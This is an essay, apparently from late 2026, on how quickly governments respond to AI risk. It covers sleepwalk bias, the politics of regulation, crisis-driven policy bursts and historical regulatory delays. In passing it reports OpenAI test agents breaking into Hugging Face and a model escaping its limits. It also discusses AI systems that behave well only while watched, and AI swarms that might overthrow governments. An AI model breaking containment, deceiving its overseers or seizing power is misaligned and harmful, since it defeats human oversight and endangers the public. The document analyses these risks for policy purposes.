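Critics who describe policymakers as sleepwalking may underestimate how well they will respond. People forecasting a disaster often leave out what others will do to prevent it, a mistake the philosopher Stefan Schubert named in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). Marx, for instance, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution.

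Schubert gives two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, all things considered, whereas a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. Since somebody usually does act, a warning read as a prediction is too pessimistic.

Some forecasts even defeat themselves. Suppose a government acts only if experts put the chance of disaster at 50% or more, and that its action would cut the chance from 80% to 5%. If an expert announces 80%, the government acts and the chance falls to 5%. If the expert announces 5%, the government does nothing and the chance stays at 80%. Any single number the expert announces will be wrong. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* therefore recommends conditional forecasts, such as "80% if the government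 does nothing and 5% if it acts", which would be accurate whether or not the government acts.

The same effect makes a successful response look like a false alarm. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers could mistake the year 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by common estimates, checking and repairing their systems. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated, although many of the programmers believed their repairs had prevented the failures.

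Both sides would expect a quiet night, so it can't settle the dispute. The sceptics' better evidence is that some countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries often depended less on old, custom software and benefited from corrected products that suppliers had made for everyone. Both sides could be right about different machines, since a bank that calculated interest from two-digit years did need to fix its software, while many devices never used the date for anything important. Schubert counts the episode among the catastrophes that could have happened without determined action, but the evidence for this is much stronger for some systems than for the world as a whole.

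Even on the generous reading, the year 2000 computer problem was an easy test. Everyone knew the deadline and understood the fault, and engineers could check a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. A bank that fixed its own machines also largely protected itself, whatever its competitors did.

Schubert added a list of conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely, and frontier AI meets several of them. He says that institutions are more likely to fail when a catastrophe arrives too fast for them to react, when it is unclear whether it will happen at all (he mentions AGI as a possible example), when voters have more immediate concerns, when conflict or free-riding gets in the way, and when the problem proves technically harder than expected. Commenters under his post raised the First World War, which came after a month of diplomacy, and the *Titanic*, which took more than two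 and a half hours to sink. Schubert replied that he had never denied that people sometimes sleepwalk and had claimed only that they do it less often than forecasters tend to think.

Nobody has a fair sample of past warnings, so the size of this bias is unknown. Schubert also warned against relaxing because of it, since optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too. Institutions adapt partly because people loudly insist that they won't, and people who expect adaptation have less reason to push for it.

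### The political case against new controls

Narayanan and Kapoor want a good deal of regulation, unlike some opponents of AI laws. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on present-day harms such as deepfakes. Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer make a purer case for light regulation. *Radical Optionality* describes his "permissionless innovation", under which governments would enforce existing laws and help industry to set voluntary standards. Supporters can point out that governments have often done more harm than good when regulating new technology.

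Altman made a milder version of the case to Politico in October 2026. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reports that he said he would reject a bargain that guaranteed no major hacks, misuse or scams, because people would do far more good than harm with AI. He said some bad things would happen "as society figures out the resilience", but he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control. Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* adds that he supported tougher rules in some areas and agreed with Amodei's call to slow the most advanced systems. He also objected to leaving powerful AI in the hands of a few companies or governments.

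This is a reasonable way to think about scams. A rule that stopped every AI-assisted fraud would also stop a great deal of useful work, and the people who missed out on a cure or a cheap tutor would never know. But Altman's exception for catastrophic risk doesn't solve the hardest problem, which is deciding whether a particular model carries such a risk. Lighter regulation gives whoever makes that decision less information.

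President Donald Trump has made the argument more aggressively. In December 2025 he moved to override state AI laws. In September 2026 he called the industry's safety warnings a "hoax" and said that new rules would drive American firms into oblivion while China raced ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*. But Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reports that he also floated further controls after an OpenAI model escaped its limits. That autumn he settled on a voluntary accord in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord does not mention government oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times.

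Opponents of regulation worry about two kinds of competition. Trump fears for American companies competing with China. Others fear for small companies competing with the leading developers, which can more easily afford lawyers and auditors. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports this second criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic. Such suspicion has a precedent in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency tycoon, asked Congress to put his industry under an underfunded and overworked regulator, according to the Los Angeles Times. Still, legislators can largely spare small firms by writing rules that apply only to the most expensive models. The concern about China is harder to address, because American legislators can't bind Chinese companies.

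Opponents also say that regulation is premature. After he testified in 2023, Altman expected Congress to pass a basic framework for advanced AI. He told Axios that Congress probably hadn't done so because the technology moves so quickly, and people struggle to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. That is a fair objection to detailed technical rules, which may be obsolete before they take effect, but not to reporting duties or outside testing, which are how a government would find out what to regulate.

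### Harm before adoption

The argument from slow adoption fails when a model can do harm before any ordinary customer uses it. A hospital may spend three years deciding whether to buy an AI system, but a hacker can start attacking that hospital the day a suitable model appears, without a committee, training programme or new building. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in their May 2026 essay that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption.

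Training and testing are a second exception. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. No hospital or bank relied on them, so no medical or financial regulator had reason to monitor them. At that stage, the developer may be the only institution able to stop the harm.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attacks the theory more broadly, disputing six of the 2025 essay's claims, including slow diffusion and the idea that people can control AI systems well enough without aligning them. It also objects to calling some dangers "speculative" and giving them lower priority. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when its true level may be zero and further research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements settled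 the question. The analogy is imperfect because studying the asteroid didn't bring it any closer, whereas developers learn what a more capable model does mostly by building one.

On cyberattack, those who expect institutions to adapt argue that the relevant test is the balance between attack and defence, not adoption. Programs that search software for weaknesses have far outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they could run these tools on their own systems first and fix what they found. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds once brought down major shopping sites and search engines.

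This works well for a large software company and less well for a hospital with old machines and two technicians. Suppose criminals can get a dangerous capability six months after a leading developer creates it, and the hospital needs two years to replace its software. The hospital is exposed for 18 months, even if defenders everywhere will win in the end. Investing in resilience could shorten that gap, but only if somebody pays for it before an attack.

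*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), published after the July attack, replies to the concern about training. It argues that known methods of control would have prevented the attack and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. It also calls for standards for how AI companies run themselves, and for more research, because it accepts that controlling increasingly capable agents is not a solved problem. If known methods could have prevented the break-in, the technical problem was manageable, but OpenAI, a leading developer, still failed to use them.

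Liability, like the existing laws that Khan relies on, works much better for a break-in than for a catastrophe. In 2025 the two also argued that a dangerous AI system would fail earlier, less important tests. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its makers would then shut it down and redesign it. This argument is persuasive for careless systems, but much less so for a system that behaves well only while it is watched. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and note that defenders can look inside the system. That may be right, but safety would then depend on techniques that developers are still working out.

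Several results would count heavily against the adaptation position. One would be the rapid spread of AI through consequential work, such as medicine or power grid control, before regulators could respond. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the rate of adoption a key metric to track. Another would be a lasting rise in damage from AI-assisted attacks even where defenders had the same tools and enough money to use them. The clearest evidence would be a serious loss of control at a developer that had carefully applied every known precaution, because negligence could not explain it.

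They also predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. People can check this prediction without waiting for a disaster. If AI clearly outperforms trained humans at either task, their belief that people using AI tools can always keep up with AI will be much harder to defend.

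## The case that governments act late but forcefully

Governments can neglect a danger for years and then, within weeks, do more about it than most people thought possible. People who hold this view expect the same to happen with AI after a big enough shock. They accept much of the "no adults" complaint about the present and, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, expect little steady adjustment before the shock.

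### Why policy changes in bursts

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the best-known explanation of this pattern in 1993. They called it punctuated equilibrium, a term palaeontologists use for species that stay much the same for ages and then change quickly. A legislature can debate only a few subjects at a time. It leaves the rest to specialists, usually a subcommittee, an agency and the firms they deal with, who mostly like things as they are. When something makes outsiders see a subject differently, newspapers cover it, politicians respond, their response brings more coverage, and the specialists lose control. This feedback can make the change far bigger than anything the specialists would have agreed to.

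American nuclear power is one of the main examples. Until the late 1960s, a single congressional committee and the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted the industry as well as regulating it, made nearly all the decisions about it. As worries about safety spread, courts, state governments and other committees got involved, and Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The accident at Three Mile Island did not happen until 1979, so a burst of government action can begin without a disaster, although a disaster can also start one.

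Baumgartner and Jones later measured yearly changes in federal spending, category by category. They found a great many tiny changes, few moderate ones and more huge ones than in a bell curve. If governments responded smoothly to events, the changes should roughly follow a bell curve, so this is good evidence that policy moves in jumps. It doesn't show whether the jumps are wise or come in time, and a jump can also remove rules, as when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978.

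John Kingdon's 1984 theory of policy windows helps explain why some shocks lead to no government action. Officials must see a problem, somebody must have a workable proposal, and politicians must be willing to act. These conditions usually develop separately, and a policy window is the short period when all three are present. Kingdon noticed that advocates often have a proposal first and then look for a problem it could solve. Supporters of public transport in American cities offered it as a solution to traffic jams, then to air pollution, and then to the energy crisis.

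By late 2026 officials could see a problem in the July attack on Hugging Face, and they had plenty of proposals. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that Amodei had published a second essay with a five-part outline of what AI legislation should include. The White House was still unwilling to act, but elections such as the November midterms can change that faster than more proposals can.

### What an AI crisis might produce

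Four months before the July attack, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of thinking to international rules in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House. They ask why governments have not agreed on binding rules for frontier AI and how a crisis could change that.

They blame weak incentives and practical obstacles rather than a lack of foresight. The United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China can't accept inspectors who would see confidential models. United Nations talks tend to settle on whatever the least willing member will accept, and most international bodies couldn't enforce a stricter rule. Private companies hold most of the relevant information. Trust in science and the media has also fallen, so governments struggle to agree on whether a danger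 is real.

A focusing event, which is a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue to the top of the political agenda, can weaken these obstacles until attention moves on. Leaders who expected acting to hurt them now expect the same of doing nothing, and people who would normally block a decision find it harder to do so. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, a lasting result depends on whether people see the event as a shared threat, somebody with accepted authority takes charge, existing laws or forums can turn decisions into action, and enough of the parties gain from keeping the reforms.

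The financial crisis of 2007–08 is one of three crises compared. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, and central banks already had powers to respond. Governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the whole financial system, and new international rules made banks hold more capital.

The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises. Little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan.

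Covid-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count but led to hardly any lasting international arrangements. Governments blamed one another, competed for vaccines and disputed where the virus came from, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate.

Three cases are a weak basis for a general rule, especially since Wilkinson and colleagues chose them for their differences. Only the financial crisis met all the conditions they consider favourable at the international level: harm to everyone, capable institutions, a clear cause and concentrated authority. An AI crisis might meet few of them. Experts already disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, the victims might all live in one country, and the government whose developer caused the harm would have a reason to play it down. That looks more like Covid than the financial crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues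 warn that governments could respond to AI as they have to climate change, with commitments too small for the problem.

The claim that governments act late but forcefully is easier to defend for a single country. Congress can regulate American developers without China's agreement, although fear of Chinese competition may still make it reluctant.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of the final stage of AGI development, with the work under way by "late 26/27/28". He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He did not think this required literal nationalisation, since the developers might work with the Pentagon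 as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

He drew on the early weeks of the pandemic for his argument. In late February 2020 he was buying masks and betting against the stock market, while New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He saw the same pattern in the development of the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full effort began that December.

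Aschenbrenner expected the same change to come from frightening demonstrations of AI, such as a model helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems by itself.

In early December 2026 no such project exists. The developers have not merged, and they still own their models and direct their own research. But parts of the forecast have come true in weaker forms. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that a commission that advises Congress on China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", and it credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream. Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Several leading developers have committed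 $2.4 billion in computing to the programme, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

National security officials have also taken a leading role, as he expected. Trump's AI task force, formed in October, is under the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But the administration still prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Vance made clear in remarks quoted in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed the voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board review of their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*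 (2026).

The forecast runs to 2028, so it hasn't failed yet, but the July attack casts some doubt on it. The attack came close to the kind of demonstration Aschenbrenner had in mind, and the American government answered mainly with a voluntary accord. Perhaps the shock was too small. Or he may have generalised from two emergencies that happened to end in huge mobilisations and left out the ones that did not.

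Aschenbrenner's latest predictions sound milder. In a November 2026 letter to investors, he reportedly expected the United States to treat AI mainly as a national security matter by 2027, with tighter export controls and limits on researchers' movements. Vesti.bg's *Изтекло писмо за ИИ* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of the letter, describes an American approach based on public-private partnerships. Aschenbrenner also has money at stake. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his hedge fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year.

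Others now argue openly for going further. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer had rejected government control in June, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for it. In Kingdon's theory, such calls are proposals that governments can take up when a problem arises, even if they may look extreme in quiet times.

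### What can go wrong with a late response

A forceful response is useless if the first great shock cannot be undone. According to the introduction to his 2026 lectures, Christiano warns that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports on experts who think superintelligence may arrive that year, because AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. Hinton said Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams.

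Aschenbrenner's own account shows how damaging delay could be. More than two years passed between Einstein's letter and the full atomic effort. He also expects AI, once it automates its own research, to make a decade's worth of progress in a year. At that speed, an equally long delay would span more than 20 years of progress at the ordinary pace.

The position also depends on a shock big enough to move politicians but small enough to survive. Suppose a government acts only after an AI incident does $10 billion of damage, and the country cannot recover from one that does $10 trillion. If the worst incident gets ten times bigger every year, the government has three years between the two, but it has only six months if the tenfold increase happens every two months. An AI system that behaved well until it could win might give no middle-sized warning.

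Even if there is time, legislators tend to guard against the disaster they have just seen. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 crisis, dealt largely with risky mortgages, complex financial bets and banks too big to fail. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after government-backed bonds, which carried little risk of default, lost value when interest rates rose. (Congress had also loosened the rules for banks of its size in 2018.) Likewise, a law written in response to the Hugging Face attack might force developers to isolate their tests properly, but it might do nothing about a model that helps someone make a virus.

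Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and only one senator voted against it. One section let investigators demand business records in terrorism cases. Some of the law's surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent and extended the rest. Intelligence officials later used the records power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, which the public learned from a leak in 2013. A federal oversight board could not find a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the collection had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Congress ended the collection in 2015.

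Emergency control of frontier AI might be harder to end, because the technology could help a government keep its power. Aschenbrenner trusts the constitution, the courts and officers who refuse illegal orders, which have restrained the American military so far. But those restraints work partly because a government needs many people's cooperation, and advanced AI could reduce that need.

### Plans made before the shock

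Justice Department officials had wanted some of the Patriot Act's powers for years before it passed, and Congress had turned down several of their requests after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. In a crisis, politicians adopt proposals that already exist. This makes hasty laws more dangerous, but it also lets people who prepare better plans influence the outcome.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements now and keep them until they can pass. An amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, was ready years before countries adopted it in 2016. A similar AI treaty would have a fixed core, optional parts to suit the crisis, and agreed "red lines" that trigger a response. Testing institutes such as AISI would have a formal role in emergencies. Governments would also define their emergency powers in advance, so that the powers apply only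 under stated conditions and courts can review them. Limits drafted before a crisis should be better than those Congress wrote in the weeks after the September 11 attacks.

Other preparations are technical, including shutdown switches in AI systems, expert teams that can work across borders, and emergency lines between governments like the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a strategy from RAND, an American research organisation, that includes "break-glass plans" for AI crises and spending now to keep the country's options open. The American task force's chairman is responsible for planning responses to AI threats, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*.

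Advance planning is a good way to avoid badly aimed laws and a partial safeguard against powers that never expire, but it helps less with timing. A draft treaty can save months of negotiation only if governments have months to act, and engineers must install a shutdown switch before anyone needs it. Preparation must also compete for attention before a crisis, when attention is hardest to get. A small staff can draft a bill before others take an interest, but it can't make a developer rebuild its systems.

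### How to tell that a burst has begun

Attention has already risen sharply. Townhall cites one poll in which most respondents favoured an immediate halt to developing superintelligence, and another in which 63% thought it could destroy humanity. The White House task force told developers in October that it would not tolerate late reports of incidents. Yet it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The Justice Department announced its own AI task force in November, but that group's tasks include advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

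More task forces would therefore be weak evidence of forceful action. Better signs would be legal penalties for developers that hide incidents, a large budget for government testing, or an order to stop a training run. Baumgartner and Jones's work suggests another sign, which is courts and congressional committees claiming a role in AI for the first time. The signs of Aschenbrenner's version would be compulsory security vetting of researchers, government guards at data centres and a forced merger of developers.

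The accord's first deadline is an early test. If a company has not hired its outside auditor by 31 December 2026, the White House can quietly set a new date or ask Congress for the power to punish the company.

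## How long institutions took with earlier technologies and emergencies

Policy may change in jumps, but the wait for a jump can be long. The table below gives three dates for each of nine cases. The first is when someone in a position to know warned of the danger. The second is when a government, or in one case the scientists themselves, first took decisive action. The third is when someone began to check compliance and had the power to punish rule-breakers, or, for emergencies, when the remedy began to work.

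| Case | First credible warning | First binding rule or decisive action | Working enforcement | Warning to action | Warning to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, US | August 1939: Einstein's letter | August 1946: Atomic Energy Act | January 1947: civilian commission takes control | 7 years | 7 years 5 months |
| Nuclear weapons, worldwide | August 1939: Einstein's letter | July 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty | February 1972: first inspection agreement under the treaty | 28 years 11 months | 32 years 6 months |
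| Recombinant DNA | June 1973: vote at a conference | July 1974: voluntary pause | June 1976: US guidelines | 1 year 1 month | 3 years |
| Ozone-depleting gases | June 1974: paper in *Nature* | September 1987: Montreal Protocol | July 1989: first limits | 13 years 3 months | 15 years 1 month |
| Over-the-counter derivatives, US | May 1998: regulator's warning | July 2010: Dodd-Frank Act | March 2013: first trades must go through clearing houses | 12 years 2 months | 14 years 10 months |
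| Social media, EU | March 2018: UN investigators on Myanmar | October 2022: Digital Services Act | December 2025: first fine | 4 years 7 months | 7 years 9 months |
| Covid-19 tests, US | 31 December 2019: China reports an outbreak | 29 February 2020: laboratories may use their own tests | Late March 2020: about 100,000 tests a day | 2 months | 3 months |
| Covid-19 vaccines, US | 31 December 2019: China reports an outbreak | 15 May 2020: Operation Warp Speed | 14 December 2020: vaccinations begin | 4½ months | 11½ months |
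| Boeing 737 MAX, US | 29 October 2018: first crash | 13 March 2019: grounding | November 2020: planes return after a redesign | 4½ months | 2 years 1 month |

Many of the starting dates are debatable, and the choice can greatly change the length of the delay. Activists warned Facebook about hate speech in Myanmar as early as 2013, and counting from then nearly doubles the wait for the Digital Services Act. In the nuclear case, a later start seems just as reasonable. In June 1945, a group of physicists in Chicago warned the US government of an arms race, and Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act 14 months later.

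### Why some cases took a decade or more

The Atomic Energy Act was fairly easy to pass because the government already owned the reactors, the materials and the secrets, so no private company stood to lose a business. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a LessWrong post, is one of the few attempts to compile how long regulation has taken. It gives only four years for the regulation of nuclear power but 33 for the creation of an independent safety regulator.

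International control was much harder. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations body own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once this system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan had failed by the end of the year. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the bomb, also called for international oversight, which made him a political target, according to the Los Angeles Times. By the time diplomats finished the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

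The treaty still achieved a good deal. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and about nine have it today. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it, states make their promises in the treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether they keep them. But 1972 is a generous date for working enforcement. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member of the treaty, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), critics of an IAEA for AI commonly point to the agency's troubles with enforcement and to how quickly AI develops.

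Institutions took about as long to respond to ozone depletion as to derivatives, but for different reasons. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed the damage, but the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, since manufacturers could easily use other propellants. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder, and countries reached a worldwide agreement only after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

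Officials disagreed about whether over-the-counter derivatives were a problem. These are private contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. In May 1998, Brooksley Born, who headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether these contracts needed stricter rules. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly opposed her. That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, came so close to collapse that the Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion private rescue. Congress still blocked Born's agency from acting, and in 2000 it exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

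This case counts against the expectation that a warning shot will bring good rules. The shock came four months after Born's warning and involved the products she had named, yet Congress moved away from regulating them. It changed course only after a far larger crisis ten years later. *Closing the “RegLag” Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) lists missing legal authority, rivalry between regulators and lack of expertise among the causes of delay, and Born faced at least the first two.

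### What the famous cases leave out

People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked and asbestos because it killed so many. Few people write about a modest hazard that a regulator handled on time, or about a frightening warning that proved baseless. Famous cases therefore overrepresent successes and disasters, so we can't use them to estimate how long institutions usually take.

The median wait from warning to action in the table is four years and seven months. It rises to nine years and seven months without the three rows on Covid-19 and the 737 MAX, which arguably belong in a separate table of emergencies. The median therefore depends on which cases the table includes.

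The best-known collection, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, also isn't a fair sample of hazards. Its first volume examined 14, including radiation, where the first reports of injury date from 1896, and asbestos, where the first clear warning came in 1898. Britain introduced its first asbestos dust rules in 1931 and a full ban in 1999. The agency recruited experts who had already studied each case, gave them seven questions to structure their chapters and had other specialists review the results, which makes the individual histories more reliable. The agency found that its cases often involved a few people deciding for many, and often lacked a mechanism for responding to early warnings. But without comparable cases that went well, we can't know whether those features caused the delays.

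The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed every standard that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, issued between 1981 and 2010. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the standards took from 15 months to 19 years to develop, and more than seven years on average. Experts and officials blamed extra procedures, changing priorities and the high standard of evidence that courts demanded for the delays.

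More than a quarter of the rules took over ten years, according to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy. The testimony also described a standard to prevent explosions of combustible dust, which OSHA still had not issued nearly six years after federal accident investigators recommended it. Two years after the recommendation, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers, and three years after that iron dust killed five more in Tennessee.

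EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue a rule, which implies an average of about five years at the EPA. GAO noted two differences that help other agencies. Clean air law requires the EPA to review certain standards regularly, and mine inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, so their agency knows the hazards before it begins to write a rule.

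These figures probably understate the full delay, because they leave out the years when a hazard was known but nobody had started work on a rule, as well as rules that the agency never finished. However, most of the hazards were familiar and harmed workers a few at a time, and an agency might move faster against something that frightened everybody.

European chemical regulation shows a similar pattern, although the figures come from a campaign group. According to the Green European Journal, the European Environmental Bureau found that officials have three weeks to allow a chemical onto the market, while restricting one takes between two and 22 years. The bureau's *Need for speed on chemical protections in Europe* gives the example of bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics. It dates the discovery of the chemical's toxicity to the 1930s, but the European Union did not classify it as a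 substance of very high concern until 2017. *Late lessons from early warnings on PFAS* (Hansen, Bunde and colleagues, 2024) describes decades of delay over PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals.

Nobody has yet produced a comparable study of AI. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* tracks six AI milestones in four jurisdictions, but gives China's median delay as about ten months in one place and 31 months in another, depending partly on how it groups the milestones. It also compares AI with aviation, which came under federal regulation 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and with the telephone, which got a federal communications regulator 58 years after it was patented. Those intervals start with an invention rather than a warning, so they make the old institutions look slower than the table above does. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*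 (2026) proposes better measures, such as the time from an event to its official reporting and from that reporting to an institutional response, but leaves the measuring to future work.

### Covid-19 tests and vaccines

The US response to Covid-19 is unusually close to a controlled comparison, because the same president and health agencies produced both a failure and a success within a year.

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed a test and sent kits to state laboratories in early February. Within days, many laboratories found that one component gave unreliable results. Reviewers later blamed contamination and a flaw in the design. Hospitals and universities could make their own tests, but the emergency rules required them to get authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration first. The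 agency relaxed this requirement on 29 February. By then American laboratories had run a few thousand tests at most.

South Korea had tested tens of thousands of people by the same date. On 27 January its officials met diagnostics companies at a railway station in Seoul and promised them quick approval, and they approved the first test about a week later. The country had changed its rules after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a related disease, when it did not have enough tests. The United States had noticed the virus too, but it failed in carrying out a decision and in correcting the mistake, because the whole country depended on one kit and the rules kept other suppliers out.

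Operation Warp Speed, which began in May, did nearly the opposite. Officials backed six vaccines based on three technologies, so that one failure would not ruin the programme. Sanofi's vaccine fell about a year behind, with little effect on the programme. The government also paid for factories and ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. This risked wasting billions of dollars but saved months, because production no longer had to wait for the trials. The trials still enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers. The FDA authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, less than seven months after the programme began.

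Pfizer, which made that vaccine with the German company BioNTech, took no American money to develop it, although it had a $1.95 billion advance order. Pfizer and Moderna both benefited from years of earlier research on coronaviruses and on the genetic technology their vaccines used. The programme was much better at making vaccines than at delivering them. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but only about three million had received a first dose by then.

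Warp Speed is good evidence that a slow government can move fast when it has a clear target and plenty of money, but weaker evidence that it could restrain AI developers. The vaccine makers wanted to sell vaccines, the government paid them to do so sooner, and nobody had to give up a profitable product. A similar programme might work well for AI safety research or for repairing hospital software, where the government would also be paying people to do more.

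### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In June 1973 researchers at a conference in New Hampshire voted to make their worries public. A committee led by Berg responded in July 1974 by asking scientists everywhere to stop the experiments it considered most dangerous.

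The pause appears to have held. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that became stricter as the risk increased, including more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored them.

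Conditions were unusually favourable for self-restraint. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, and many depended on the same source of funds. A scientist who delayed lost some months and perhaps a discovery, but not large sums of money. The weakened bacteria also let researchers continue most of their planned work. *Exploring Known Unknowns* adds that scientists knew Congress was considering legislation and feared legal liability, which made governing themselves more attractive.

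The Asilomar conference also left out two difficult subjects, commerce and biological weapons. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, and Congress considered several bills in 1977 to bind them but passed none. The Soviet Union used recombinant DNA in a huge secret weapons programme. The scientists at Asilomar could hardly have stopped that, but the restraint worked among people who broadly trusted one another and did not reach the actor with the worst intentions.

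The experiments turned out to be much safer than many people had feared, and NIH began to relax its rules within a few years. The pause shows that scientists can stop their research, but not that stopping prevented a disaster. If the danger had been real and the research had already been worth billions, what followed the pause could have been very different.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

By 2018 American aviation had one of the best safety records of any industry. In the nine years before the first 737 MAX crash, accidents on US passenger airlines killed one passenger. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had technical staff, legal power and decades of experience, and regulators abroad generally trusted its judgement.

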